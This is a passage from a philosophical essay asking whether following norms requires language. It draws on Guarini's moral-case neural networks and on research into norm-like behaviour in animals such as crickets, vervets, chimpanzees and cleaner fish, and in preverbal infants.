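Comparing species cannot easily show whether control or language matters more, because humans are exceptional in both. People also gain control partly through language. For example, when experimenters tell volunteers in advance which option pays best, the volunteers give less weight to what they then experience. Colombo may be right that people rely on control to keep norms, but language could still have helped them develop that control.

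In Colombo's account, biologically arbitrary goals and flexible control go together, but an artificial learner can have one without the other. Engineers can easily give a machine an arbitrary goal, because they can reward any outcome. The café robot could learn to leave the regulars' table free just as it learned to avoid boiling water. Flexible control is harder to give it. If the robot moved to a café where the regulars sat by the door, it might adjust after a few disapproving looks, or it might need thousands of new training runs. Experiments with agents that learn from sanctions can test for this flexibility.

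### Small networks and the problem of revision

Between about 2005 and 2013, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify moral cases. The experiments are now dated, but they raised a problem that larger networks do not automatically solve. Guarini was interested in particularism, the view, associated with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, that good moral judgement does not depend on principles. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people could classify situations without principles.

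Guarini used simple recurrent networks, which take in a description one item at a time. After each item, the network copies the activity of its middle layer and feeds the copy back in with the next item, so its response to a motive can depend on the act that came before. In each case, one person killed another or allowed another to die, and another item gave a motive or consequence, such as self-defence or making money. Guarini trained the network to classify cases as permissible or impermissible, giving it verdicts but no principles, and it then classified new combinations reasonably well.

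Guarini then examined how the trained network had arranged the cases. Dancy holds that a feature can count against an act in one situation and in favour of it in another, depending on the rest of the situation. Guarini found problems with reading the network this holistically. Its activation space made more sense in terms of contributory standards, which are features that count for or against an act without settling the matter. Killing, for example, may count against an act even when self-defence outweighs it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* treats such standards as attempts to put the dimensions along which cases resemble one another into statements short and simple enough for a person to survey.

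Revising a moral verdict proved harder to explain than reaching one. People often revise their views by comparing two cases that differ in a single respect. In a pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another watches his cousin drown for the same reason. Someone who thought that letting a person die was much less serious than killing may change their mind, and then reconsider other cases of letting die. A network that takes one case at a time cannot compare two cases, isolate the difference and determine whether it matters. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle.

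In our two-dimensional example, correcting one verdict can also change an unrelated one. Suppose a teacher explains that the crayons belong to the whole class, so the child who took one did nothing wrong. If we add the crayon to the acceptable examples, their average moves from (2, 8) to about (2.7, 6.3). The crayon's squared distance from "acceptable" falls to about 12.9, against 17 from "wrong", so its verdict changes as intended. But the verdict also changes for a child who takes a classmate's scarf without asking, at (5, 4). Before the lesson, the scarf's squared distances were 25 from "acceptable" and 13 from "wrong". Now they are about 10.9 and 13, so taking the scarf counts as acceptable, though the teacher never mentioned scarves. A child who grasped the principle would extend the new verdict to the class's paper and glue, but would still judge taking the scarf to be wrong.

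The teacher's use of words does not show that the learner needs them. The learner needs a way to group shared belongings and change its verdicts on them together. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, holds that a network of this kind cannot represent or offer reasons by itself, but that higher-order processes could use its similarity space to reason from case to case. Such processes might compare cases without sentences. The difficulty therefore applies to a classifier on its own, and other learners without language may be able to avoid it.

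Guarini's networks received numbers rather than text, but they also had a good deal of help, because Guarini had already divided each situation into agents, acts, motives and consequences. He had thus done a large part of the moral judgment, such as deciding that a death in a hospital is a case of allowing someone to die in order to make money.

Most later research on moral judgement in machines has used language models. A partial exception is a 2020 study by Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths, who trained a network on numerical codes for dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare. By looking at where the network predicted people's choices better than a simpler model did, they were able to identify and state considerations that the simpler model had left out. Again, people had chosen the features in advance, and the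 network learned to predict choices rather than to act on a norm.

In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Matthew Brown argues that Churchland's framework still applies to current networks. Brown, whose dissertation committee Churchland chaired, considers the technical advances since the 1980s enormous but mostly philosophically insignificant, because what a network knows is still a map of similarities encoded in its connections. He also notes that Churchland's example networks typically took in images or sounds, whereas language models learn about the world second-hand, through text. Because of this difference, a language model that judges a new kind of theft correctly is evidence that moral knowledge can reside in connection strengths, but not that a learner could acquire it without words.

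### A norm or a list of verdicts

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that anything people can learn from cases must have a pattern. We learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases in ways that others can follow. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, no set of examples could teach us to recognize a new one. So right acts must share some pattern in their non-moral features, however complicated.

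A particularist might reply that right acts only resemble one another, as members of a family do, but being closer to one prototype than to another is also a pattern. In our example we can state the pattern: taking something is acceptable if the owner's willingness exceeds the loss. The network contains no such sentence, just as the hoverfly does not represent the formula for its turn. In a large network, stating the pattern might take a formula with billions of terms, too many for anyone to survey. So Churchland can be right that the learner consults no rule, even if its judgments always follow a pattern that some rule could describe.

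The argument shows that there is something to learn, but the pattern in the examples may not match the norm. If a teacher scolds only the noisy children who take things, a network trained on her reactions may learn to detect noise rather than theft. Any finite set of verdicts also fits many patterns, as Kripke's puzzle shows.

A network may also memorize verdicts without finding any pattern that covers new cases, so a perfect score on the cases it was trained on does not show that it has found one. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the label of virtually every training picture, although the labels had no pattern that could help with new pictures.

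To test whether a network tracks the norm against stealing, we would have to compare pairs of cases that differ only in who owns the banana, or only in the scene. If its verdicts followed ownership across many such pairs, including situations quite unlike those in its training, it would be hard to argue that it had only memorised a list or learned about noise.

These clusters would not settle whether the network treated theft as forbidden. If the engineers had swapped the labels "acceptable" and "wrong" throughout training, it could have developed the same clusters with the names reversed. Churchland would answer that moral knowledge includes knowing how to act, and that a trained brain connects what it recognises to what it does. But recognising a theft can lead to very different behaviour, since a pickpocket has to judge how unwilling an owner is at least as well as a police officer does.

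## Whether animals hold one another to norms

How an animal reacts when a companion breaks an apparent norm is easier to observe than what it thinks about the breach, so *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying the reactions first. Researchers disagree about which mental capacities underlie human norms, so they also disagree about what to test for in animals. Research on animal culture had the same problem in the 1990s, when sceptics insisted that real culture requires teaching and imitation. It progressed once researchers agreed to identify socially learned traditions first and ask afterwards how the animals learned them.

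### Patterns that others keep up

Westra and colleagues want to identify normative regularities. They define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". The community can be as small as a pair, and its members need not all behave alike, since in many patterns different animals have different roles. A pattern is socially maintained when individuals keep to it because of how others react to conformity or deviation. The reaction may harm the animal, as an attack or a refusal to cooperate does, or benefit it, as tolerance or higher status does. The others need not intend a harmful reaction as punishment. If they avoid an animal merely because its odd behaviour confuses them, it is still worse off for behaving oddly.

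Animals can copy the majority without holding one another to a norm. Monsó and Moore mention an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate and then preferred males of the same colour as those females' mates. Such preferences can spread into local traditions, which can persist simply because each newcomer copies them. Nothing suggests that flies treat one another worse for choosing the other colour, and unless they do, their tradition is not a normative regularity.

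Researchers can look for social maintenance by recording how bystanders treat animals that conform and animals that don't, or by checking whether animals conform less when they are alone. Both methods are hard to use when nearly every animal conforms. For such cases, Westra and Andrews (2022) suggest in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that we ask how others would react to a violation. Experimenters may have to stage one to find out.

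### The march of the Mormon crickets

When Mormon crickets in western North America run short of protein and salt, their best remaining source is other crickets. Millions of them march in bands that can be 10 kilometres long. Each cricket chases those in front and flees those behind, and one that stops is likely to be eaten.

In *The Social Context of Cannibalism in Migratory Bands of the Mormon Cricket* (2010), Bazazi, Ioannou and colleagues glued 96 crickets, facing in different directions, to wooden blocks in the path of two bands in Utah. They filmed each trial for five minutes and counted 2,056 encounters with marching crickets in total. Of these, 1,258 led to an attack and 734 to a bite. The marchers were more likely to approach crickets that were side-on to the march than those in line with it.

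The crickets therefore march in line partly because of what happens to those that don't, which fits the definition of a normative regularity. Westra and Andrews accept this result and argue that some human norms may work in much the same way. Someone who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks gets jostled, and may learn to walk without thinking of a rule. Andrews and colleagues say they deliberately made the definition permissive, because a narrower one might exclude unfamiliar mechanisms before anyone had studied them.

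But the crickets seem to be reacting to food rather than to a breach of a norm. A marcher that reached a glued cricket was about equally likely to attack whichever part of the body it reached. Stephen Simpson and colleagues found in 2006 that crickets with enough protein and salt ate one another less. A well-fed band would probably leave a stationary cricket alone, whereas people who have eaten still object to queue-jumpers.

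So a normative regularity need not involve a norm, if a norm is a standard that conduct can violate. A cricket that stops becomes easy to catch, but it has done nothing incorrect. Westra and Andrews suggest that researchers who want a narrower category could limit it to regularities that persist after the reactions end. This would probably exclude the crickets, and researchers still would not have to determine what the animals are thinking.

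### Joining a new group

Primates that move between groups are good subjects for this research because they arrive with habits that may differ from the local ones. Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten reported the best-known experiment in 2013. They offered pink and blue corn to four groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa, a total of 109 animals. At first, the pink corn tasted bitter in two groups and the blue corn tasted bitter in the other two. Months later, when both colours tasted fine, the groups still preferred the colour they were used to, and 26 of 27 new infants ate it too. Ten males then moved to groups with the opposite preference. Nine switched colours, and the one that did not had taken the top rank in his new group.

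The males gave up food that nobody was competing for, which suggests a strong motive, but it need not have been social pressure. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* points out that a newcomer can benefit from learning from residents, because it doesn't know the local feeding sites and may meet unfamiliar foods. The males could have been copying residents out of caution, as a traveller might drink bottled water because the locals do. Vervets also attend to more than what the majority does. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* found that two wild groups learning to open peanuts favoured the most successful technique and the techniques of high-ranking animals, with only weak support for copying the most common one.

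The top-ranking male is intriguing because he had the least to fear from the others. But he is only one monkey, and he may have paid less attention to what they ate. Westra and colleagues note that the experiment leaves unclear whether social maintenance played any part. To find out, we would need to know whether residents treated a newcomer worse for eating the wrong colour.

An experiment on captive chimpanzees came closer to separating conformity from the search for good food. Lydia Hopper and colleagues (2011) taught the top-ranking female of one group to trade one kind of token for carrots. Most of the others discovered that they could trade a different kind for grapes, which they liked better, but they kept trading for carrots. They may have valued doing what she did, or they may have acted out of habit. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned* describes the same objection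 to earlier primate studies, in which animals that seemed to return to the majority's technique may only have returned to the one they had learned first. Westra and colleagues suggest letting the chimpanzees choose in private. If they then chose grapes, habit would be a poor explanation for why they had kept trading for carrots.

Even conformity without pressure is far from universal. *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches* contrasts the vervets with captive chimpanzees that did not conform after moving. It also contrasts nine-spined sticklebacks, which adjust to the feeding sites their group uses, with guppies, which keep to their own sites.

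The evidence that conforming brings social benefits is even weaker. In one zoo, female chimpanzees had a tradition of walking with their arms crossed, which makes walking less efficient. Of two females who joined the group, one soon took up the walk, and two years later she seemed better integrated than the other, who had not. The group may have rewarded her for conforming, or she may simply have been more sociable, and so more likely to copy others and quicker to make friends. Two animals are too few to tell which. Westra and colleagues recommend checking whether the group treats a newcomer better after she adopts the tradition, while accounting for other ways of making friends, such as grooming.

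### Punishment by bystanders

A victim that hits back may only be angry about its own loss. Many researchers therefore look for third-party punishment, in which a bystander that has lost nothing punishes the offender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals, some sceptics hold that only third-party punishment can show that an animal is reacting to a broken norm rather than to not getting what it wanted.

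According to the entry, cleaner fish are arguably the clearest animal case. These fish prefer the mucus of their larger "clients" to the parasites, and a client that loses mucus is likely to swim off. Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary (2010) let pairs of cleaners feed from a plate that held fish flakes and tastier pieces of prawn. When either fish ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away. Males chased females that had eaten prawn, and the females then ate less of it.

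The male counts as a third party because it is the client that loses mucus, but he also loses a meal when the client leaves. In a later experiment, Raihani and colleagues found that males punished more severely when the departing client was worth more to them. The female's restraint is a good example of social maintenance, but the male's anger over a lost meal is enough to explain it.

Katrin Riedl, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2012) tested chimpanzees in a setup that separated these motives. A chimpanzee could make stolen food drop out of the thief's reach, whether the food had been taken from it or from another chimpanzee. Dominant chimpanzees did this when the food was their own, but they did not punish thefts from others, even when the victim was a relative.

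The result is a serious problem for the claim that chimpanzees enforce norms against theft, though chimpanzees in separate cages may not do everything they would in a group. Malini Suchak and colleagues (2016) gave a group of 11 chimpanzees a task in which two or three had to pull at the same time to get food. When freeloaders tried to take the food, dominant chimpanzees sometimes intervened against them. They may have done so for the victim's sake, but may also have had an interest in keeping the peace or getting the food.

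Chimpanzees seem interested in seeing some individuals punished. In an experiment that Westra and colleagues describe, one person gave someone food and another teased someone by withholding it. Chimpanzees were more willing to open a door to keep watching an attack on the teaser than an attack on the generous person. They evidently distinguished the two, but disliking the teaser could explain their behavior even if they didn't think the teaser deserved the attack.

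We should not require third-party punishment before crediting any animal with a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that people's willingness to punish on behalf of others varies between cultures and may be lower than laboratory games suggest. A community could maintain a norm through retaliation by victims and everyone's choice of partners. Third-party punishment is valuable evidence because it helps rule out self-interest, so where it is absent, other evidence would have to rule that out.

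### Videos of infanticide

Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) looked for a reaction from bystanders who had lost nothing and faced no risk. They showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees killing an infant. The subjects looked much longer at these than at videos of aggression between adults, a monkey hunt or nut-cracking. This could mean they recognised the attack as a violation.

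It could also mean that the attack surprised them, the way infants are surprised when a ball seems to pass through a wall. Monsó and Moore point out that only one chimpanzee displayed at the screen and that the others showed no sign of negative arousal. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may detect such violations but react emotionally only to those within their own group, while Monsó and Moore wonder whether the chimpanzees just don't care very much.

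Chimpanzees' screams in response to real attacks on infants are better evidence than looking time, because a scream can affect what the attacker does. But if bystanders screamed just as much when a falling branch hurt an infant, we would have little reason to think they were objecting to the attacker's conduct.

### Unequal pay

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which female capuchin monkeys traded tokens with an experimenter for food. The monkeys usually accepted cucumber when their partner also got cucumber, but when the partner got a grape, they often refused to go on, and some threw the cucumber back. The result became famous as evidence of a sense of fairness.

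A monkey that sees grapes may simply hope for one. Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2017) proposed that animals in such tests are disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them something better. In their experiment, chimpanzees refused poorer food more often when a person rather than a machine gave it to them, but the presence of a partner who received better food made no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Radovanović and colleagues dispute this explanation in a 2025 study.

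More seriously, the original effect may not be general. Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024) pooled 23 studies of 18 species, with more than 60,000 observations, in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward. They found no evidence that animals refused because others had received more. Some species might still mind inequality, or show that they do in ways such tests do not measure. But a strong and widespread aversion should have been visible in that much data.

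Even a clear aversion to getting less than a partner would be weak evidence of norms. A guest who complains about a small slice of cake may just want more cake, whether or not he thinks the slices are unfair. An objection from the guest with the larger slice would be stronger evidence. *¿Normatividad primitiva en primates no humanos?* (Danón, 2024) cites evidence that chimpanzees sometimes refuse a reward that is better than their partner's. Wanting more food cannot explain these refusals, though fear of a jealous partner might.

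### What the main models require of a mind

Suppose a chimpanzee screams when it sees an adult hit an infant. Theories of norm psychology differ on what must happen in the chimpanzee's mind for the scream to be a response to a norm.

Kristin Andrews's theory of naïve normativity requires the least of the chimpanzee. The animal must be able to recognise others as agents, tell group members from outsiders, learn the group's ways from others, and be sensitive to whether an act is appropriate by those ways. This sensitivity can consist of feelings, such as distress when somebody departs from the group's ways. On this view, the scream could be a normative response even if the chimpanzee has not stored a rule.

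Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, objects that Andrews supports these requirements with different behaviours. For example, chimpanzees learn from one another to patrol their borders, and they sometimes intervene to protect infants. Andrews needs a single behaviour that meets all the requirements. This is a fair objection to the present evidence. The crossed-arm walk is evidently learned, but we don't know that anyone minds when a female walks normally. Chimpanzees do react to attacks on infants, but we don't know that they learned to do so from their group.

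Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose that people have an inborn system for norms. It learns the rules of the surrounding community, stores them, and motivates people to follow them and to punish violators, whether or not they expect to benefit. On this theory, our chimpanzee would need to have stored a rule like "adults must not hit infants", and this rule would have to cause the scream. Most defenders of the theory think that only humans have such a system, though the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has argued that other great apes might share it. The results of Riedl and colleagues count more heavily against the idea that other apes share this system than against Andrews's theory, because many versions of the norm-system theory treat the urge to punish as part of the system.

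Michael Tomasello argues that holding others to norms requires shared intentionality, the ability to think of oneself and a partner as a "we" with a joint goal. Partners then feel they owe it to each other to do their part, and people later extend this attitude to their whole group. On this view, a chimpanzee that objects to another's behavior is enforcing a norm only if it objects on behalf of the group and not just itself. Some apes and dogs try to re-engage a partner who breaks off a joint activity, which suggests they grasp something about acting together. But an animal may do this just because it wants the game to continue, without thinking its partner owes it anything, and it is unclear whether any animal takes the perspective of a whole group.

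Cecilia Heyes argues that compliance and enforcement arise from general learning processes that many animals share, not from an inborn norm system, and that only explicit thought about norms depends on verbal commentary. A young chimpanzee could learn implicitly that hitting infants brings trouble, and come to dislike it when others do it. Monsó and Moore argue that Heyes faces a dilemma. If implicit learning is enough for normativity, a great many simple animals will have it. If commentary is necessary, the definition excludes animals before anyone has examined them.

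They also distinguish two forms of commentary. Someone who says "I don't like what you are doing" reports a feeling, whereas "What you are doing is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that does not depend on the speaker's feelings. Because language can express either, learning to talk does not by itself explain how anyone gets from disliking an act to judging it inappropriate. The same question arises about the scream. Heyes still has to explain that step, and Andrews needs evidence that some animals have taken it without words.

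### Standards for tools

Birch's proposal about toolmaking is one possible explanation of this step. Our ancestors could have come to control their social conduct in the way they already controlled the shaping of an axe. Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra reply that control of this kind is probably widespread among animals. Laura Danón agreed in 2026 that skilled animals can have some understanding of standards. Both replies cite chimpanzees' termite probes.

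An animal that replaces a bent probe need not have a standard for probes, because it may only want termites. We could tell the difference if it went on correcting a probe that was already catching plenty. Wild chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire do something similar. Neighbouring communities prefer different materials, wood or stone, for their nut-cracking hammers. Females that move in from a community with more efficient tools adopt the less efficient local ones, although better materials are available.

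These females would have kept their old technique if they cared only about nuts. The local technique evidently matters to them, so it is a better candidate for a standard than the termite probes. But their switch does not show that they consider the old technique wrong. Westra and colleagues say the cause of the change is still unclear, and we do not know how residents react to a female who keeps using her old kind of hammer.

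### What the hypothesis predicts

Sánchez mainly objects that the claim that animals have norms does not guide research. If the claim concerns only behaviour, it reveals little about minds. Bees and taxi drivers, for example, both find their way around, but by very different means. If it concerns minds, it should make predictions that rival explanations do not, and Sánchez finds that its advocates mostly argue that animals could have norms without particular human abilities. Westra and Andrews themselves concede that their pluralism, on which many unrelated mechanisms sustain norms, makes very few general predictions about how minds process norms.

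The complaint seems right about the general claim, but a claim about a particular regularity can yield predictions, for example about a vervet that has switched to the local colour of corn.

| Why it eats the local colour | Would it return to its old colour when alone? | Would it react to others that ate the wrong colour? |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned from residents what is good to eat | No | No |
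| It fears how residents treat deviants | Yes | Not necessarily |
| It follows a norm | Usually not | Probably |

If a monkey went back to its old food colour when alone, that would be good evidence of a normative regularity, because its conformity would depend on the others. But it would also be evidence that the monkey did not follow a norm. If it kept to the local colour even when alone, it might be following a norm or might only have learned what was good to eat, and its reaction to others would help us decide which. Experiments designed only to detect social maintenance will therefore not show whether animals follow norms.

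Sceptics often add that we should prefer the explanation that credits an animal with simpler mental processes, a principle known as Morgan's Canon. Danón replies that this favours the sceptics only if sensitivity to norms has to be sophisticated. A sense that an act is out of place may be no more complex than the calculations about rank and advantage that sceptics attribute to the same animals. If so, we cannot choose between the explanations on simplicity alone, and we need predictions like those in the table.

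### How far the evidence goes

Animals conform to many patterns that would count as norms among people, and sometimes they do so because of how others react, as female cleaner fish do. There is also good evidence that some animals track these norms. Danón recounts de Waal's observation that infant primates can ignore the rules of rank, for instance by approaching a dominant animal's food, but that adults begin to punish them for it as the infants grow up. So the adults respond to the offender's age as well as to the act. When two chimpanzees change places in the hierarchy, the direction of their submissive greetings changes too. Like moving the kitchen hatch in the café, this shows that the greetings depend on rank and not on a fixed habit towards a particular individual.

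Such deference does not show that chimpanzees follow a norm, because fear of a stronger rival could explain it. To follow a norm, an animal would have to treat acts as fitting or unfitting and correct its own behaviour. In chimpanzees without human training, the protests against attacks on infants are the most promising sign of this. Westra and colleagues also mention chimpanzees and bonobos that learned to communicate with printed symbols and used the symbol for "bad" to describe their own naughty behaviour. But people had taught them the symbol, and the apes may have understood it as a name for whatever got them into trouble. Even de Waal, a leading advocate of the case for animal norms, thought it highly speculative that other animals had internalised them.

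## What infants and people without language show

Human infants grow into adults who follow norms, so what they do before they can speak may show where that ability begins. However, "preverbal" infants already understand some words. In 2012 Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley found that six- to nine-month-olds tend to look at the right picture when a parent names a food or a body part. Infants this young are still unlikely to understand words like "wrong" or "should".

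### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. After many repetitions, an experimenter let each infant choose between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

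In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested that the infants chose the helper only because they liked seeing the climber bounce up and down when it reached the top. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point up the hill, so infants could not tell what it was trying to do. When the eyes did point uphill, infants preferred the helper even without the bouncing.

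Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a version in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt confirmed this. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used the hill version again, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

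The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments. Kelsey Lucca, Francis Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, published the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). More than 30 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, and 567 provided usable data. In the main condition, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

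This is strong evidence against a large preference in the hill experiment, and it matters more than the original result because the sample was much bigger. It does not show that infants are indifferent to helping in general. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in a different scene, involving a ball, and suggests that where infants look may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* argues that the failures should be weighed against studies of other behaviour, such as comforting and physical harm. That is reasonable, but many of those studies were also small, and the hill experiment looked convincing too before many laboratories repeated it.

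Recording brain activity avoids the problem of unreliable reaching. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues showed 36 six-month-olds and 37 twelve-month-olds the box scene, followed by pictures of the helper and the hinderer. A brain response associated with social perception differed between the two pictures, while one associated with attention did not. The social response was stronger for the hinderer, but in 2015 Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues had found it stronger for the helper. Infants' brains may well distinguish the two characters, but the recordings don't show that infants think worse of either.

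### Liking, expecting and judging

A choice experiment measures what infants prefer. Many other experiments measure how long infants look at an event before turning away. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so an experimenter can show them two endings to a scene and infer which one surprised them more.

In the 2007 study, both age groups reached for the helper, but only the ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer. The six-month-olds apparently liked the helper without expecting the climber to like it too. Longer looking is ambiguous, because researchers usually treat the same behavior as a sign of preference when two characters appear side by side and as a sign of surprise when events appear one after another. An experiment's design can justify one reading over the other.

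Preferring someone, or being surprised by them, is different from judging that they did something wrong. I can prefer one neighbour to another without thinking the second has done wrong, and I can be surprised when a mean neighbour is generous. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom claimed only that infants' evaluations have one component of moral judgement. The infants had no stake in whether the climber reached the top, so their preference did not come from being helped or hindered themselves.

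That rules out the simplest kind of self-interest, but partiality can still explain what infants prefer. In a 2013 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, infants chose between crackers and green beans, then watched one puppet share their taste and another reject it. Nine- and fourteen-month-olds preferred characters who harmed the puppet with the other taste. It seems more likely that they liked whoever mistreated a puppet they disliked than that they were applying a norm against harm with an exception for that puppet.

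Earlier work by Hamlin and colleagues somewhat supports a more norm-like reading. In 2011 they reported that eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that was unkind to a previous hinderer over one that was kind to it, whereas five-month-olds preferred the kind puppet whoever the target was. The older infants evidently took the target's past conduct into account. They might have thought the hinderer deserved the unkindness, but they might instead have disliked the hinderer and sided with its opponent, as with the green beans.

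In *Moral Babies?* (2025), Hamlin and Yuen review this literature and consider the evidence for early moral distinctions highly compelling. They report that infants' responses vary with an actor's intentions and a victim's need. They leave open whether the norm that infants see broken is moral or only a social expectation. That question assumes that infants see a norm being broken, but they may see only something they dislike or did not expect.

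### Fair shares

Experiments on sharing test a standard that is easier to state than "be helpful". In 2012 Stephanie Sloane, Renée Baillargeon and David Premack showed 19-month-olds a person dividing two toys between two toy giraffes that moved and talked. The infants looked longer when one giraffe got both toys than when each got one. This difference disappeared when the giraffes stayed still and silent, so the infants were not just reacting to an uneven display.

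In a second experiment, 21-month-olds saw two people who had been asked to tidy up some toys. The infants did not seem surprised when both people had worked and both were rewarded equally. But when one had done all the work while the other played, the infants looked longer if both were rewarded equally, a sign of surprise. We would expect this of a learner that tracks a norm connecting reward with work, though most children understand many words by 21 months.

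Younger infants also notice how characters share. *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* reports that ten-month-olds responded differently when a newcomer took something from a character that had shared equally than from one that had not. In one control, the newcomer only slid a cup sideways, which helps check whether the infants were responding merely to movement near one of the characters.

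Infants may expect equal shares because most of the sharing they have seen was equal, much as they expect a ball to stop at a wall. But Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville (2011) found some evidence that infants' expectations about sharing are connected with how they share. They showed 15-month-olds equal and unequal divisions of food, and later asked each infant to share one of two toys. Infants who handed over the toy they liked better had mostly looked longer at the unequal division, while those who handed over the other toy had mostly looked longer at the equal one. This may be because generous infants come from generous families and have seen more equal sharing at home. The experiment also did not test whether infants who kept the better toy treated this as a lapse.

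### Punishing an aggressor

Infants cannot chase a wrongdoer, so Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, let eight-month-olds act by looking. When an infant looked steadily at one of two shapes on a screen, a stone fell and crushed that shape. After some practice, the infant watched one shape attack the other and then had ten more chances to look.

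In the first experiment, the odds of looking at the aggressor roughly doubled after the attack. The evidence that the attack changed where infants looked was weak, because the data were only about 2.5 times as likely with such an effect as without one. A repeat with 24 new infants gave strong evidence, with a ratio of about 24.

Kanakogi and colleagues also ran three control experiments, each with another 24 infants. If the infants had merely found the aggressor interesting, they should also have looked at it more when the object that fell on it landed softly, but they did not. They also did not look at it more when looking at a shape made the stone fall on it only half the time, so they seem to have cared whether their own gaze caused the crushing. When the shapes had no eyes and did not move by themselves, the infants did not single out the one that caused a collision, although the evidence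 for this was weak.

These controls are good evidence that infants were choosing what would happen to the aggressor, but they do not show why. An infant who dislikes a character might enjoy crushing it, just as the chimpanzees that opened a door to watch an attack on a teaser may only have disliked the teaser. To separate dislike from punishment, experimenters could let infants become fond of one shape and then have that shape attack a stranger. If the infants still crushed it, they would be responding to what it had done. Experimenters could also show a shape striking the same blow in self-defence. If infants spared that shape, they would be tracking something closer to a norm against aggression than to a dislike of hitting.

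### Children who already speak

By the age of three, children protest when someone breaks a rule, in a way that is hard to mistake for surprise. In a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, children learned a simple game, and a puppet then made a wrong move. The children, especially the three-year-olds, objected and tried to teach the puppet the right move. They did not object when the puppet did the same thing outside the game, so they cannot simply have disliked the action.

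The adults in that experiment had told the children how the game went. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed the instructions. Sixty-four three-year-olds watched an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, such as pushing a block along a board with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter. The adult either handled the objects confidently, as if this was how they were normally used, or seemed puzzled and made up the action on the spot. For half of the children in each group, the adult made eye contact and addressed them by name. The others happened to see an adult busy at another table.

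A puppet then got the block into the gutter by tilting the board. Children who had seen the confident adult protested in an average of 2.5 of four tasks, compared with 1.1 for those who had seen the puzzled adult. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. Children copied the confident adult more often, but even among the tasks in which they had copied the action fully, they protested more after seeing the confident adult. This suggests that they were not protesting only because the puppet did not do what they had just done.

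So a child can pick up a norm from an adult who neither states it nor intends to teach it. Children in this experiment arguably saw too many norms, because 17 of the 32 who had watched the puzzled adult also protested at least once. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the learner needs language. These children had been hearing "that's not how we do it" for years, and many of them used such phrases to correct the puppet. They may have learned through talk that confident adults are usually following a rule.

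Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, found signs of children enforcing norms when they still say very little. This is the closest the infant evidence comes to showing norm-following before speech. But 18-month-olds understand far more than they say, possibly including some normative words. The most helpful experiment would adapt the 2011 study for infants of about ten months, letting them push a misplaced object back without being asked.

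### Growing up without a language

Infants differ from adults in much more than language, so it would be better to study adults who never learned one. Some deaf people come close to this, because a child who cannot hear speech and has nobody around her who signs cannot learn her family's language. Such children usually invent gestures, known as homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues have found that these gestures have a consistent order and that children can use them to comment on kinds of animal as well as on a particular animal in front of them. Homesigners therefore have some means of expressing general thoughts, but they have had to create most of it themselves.

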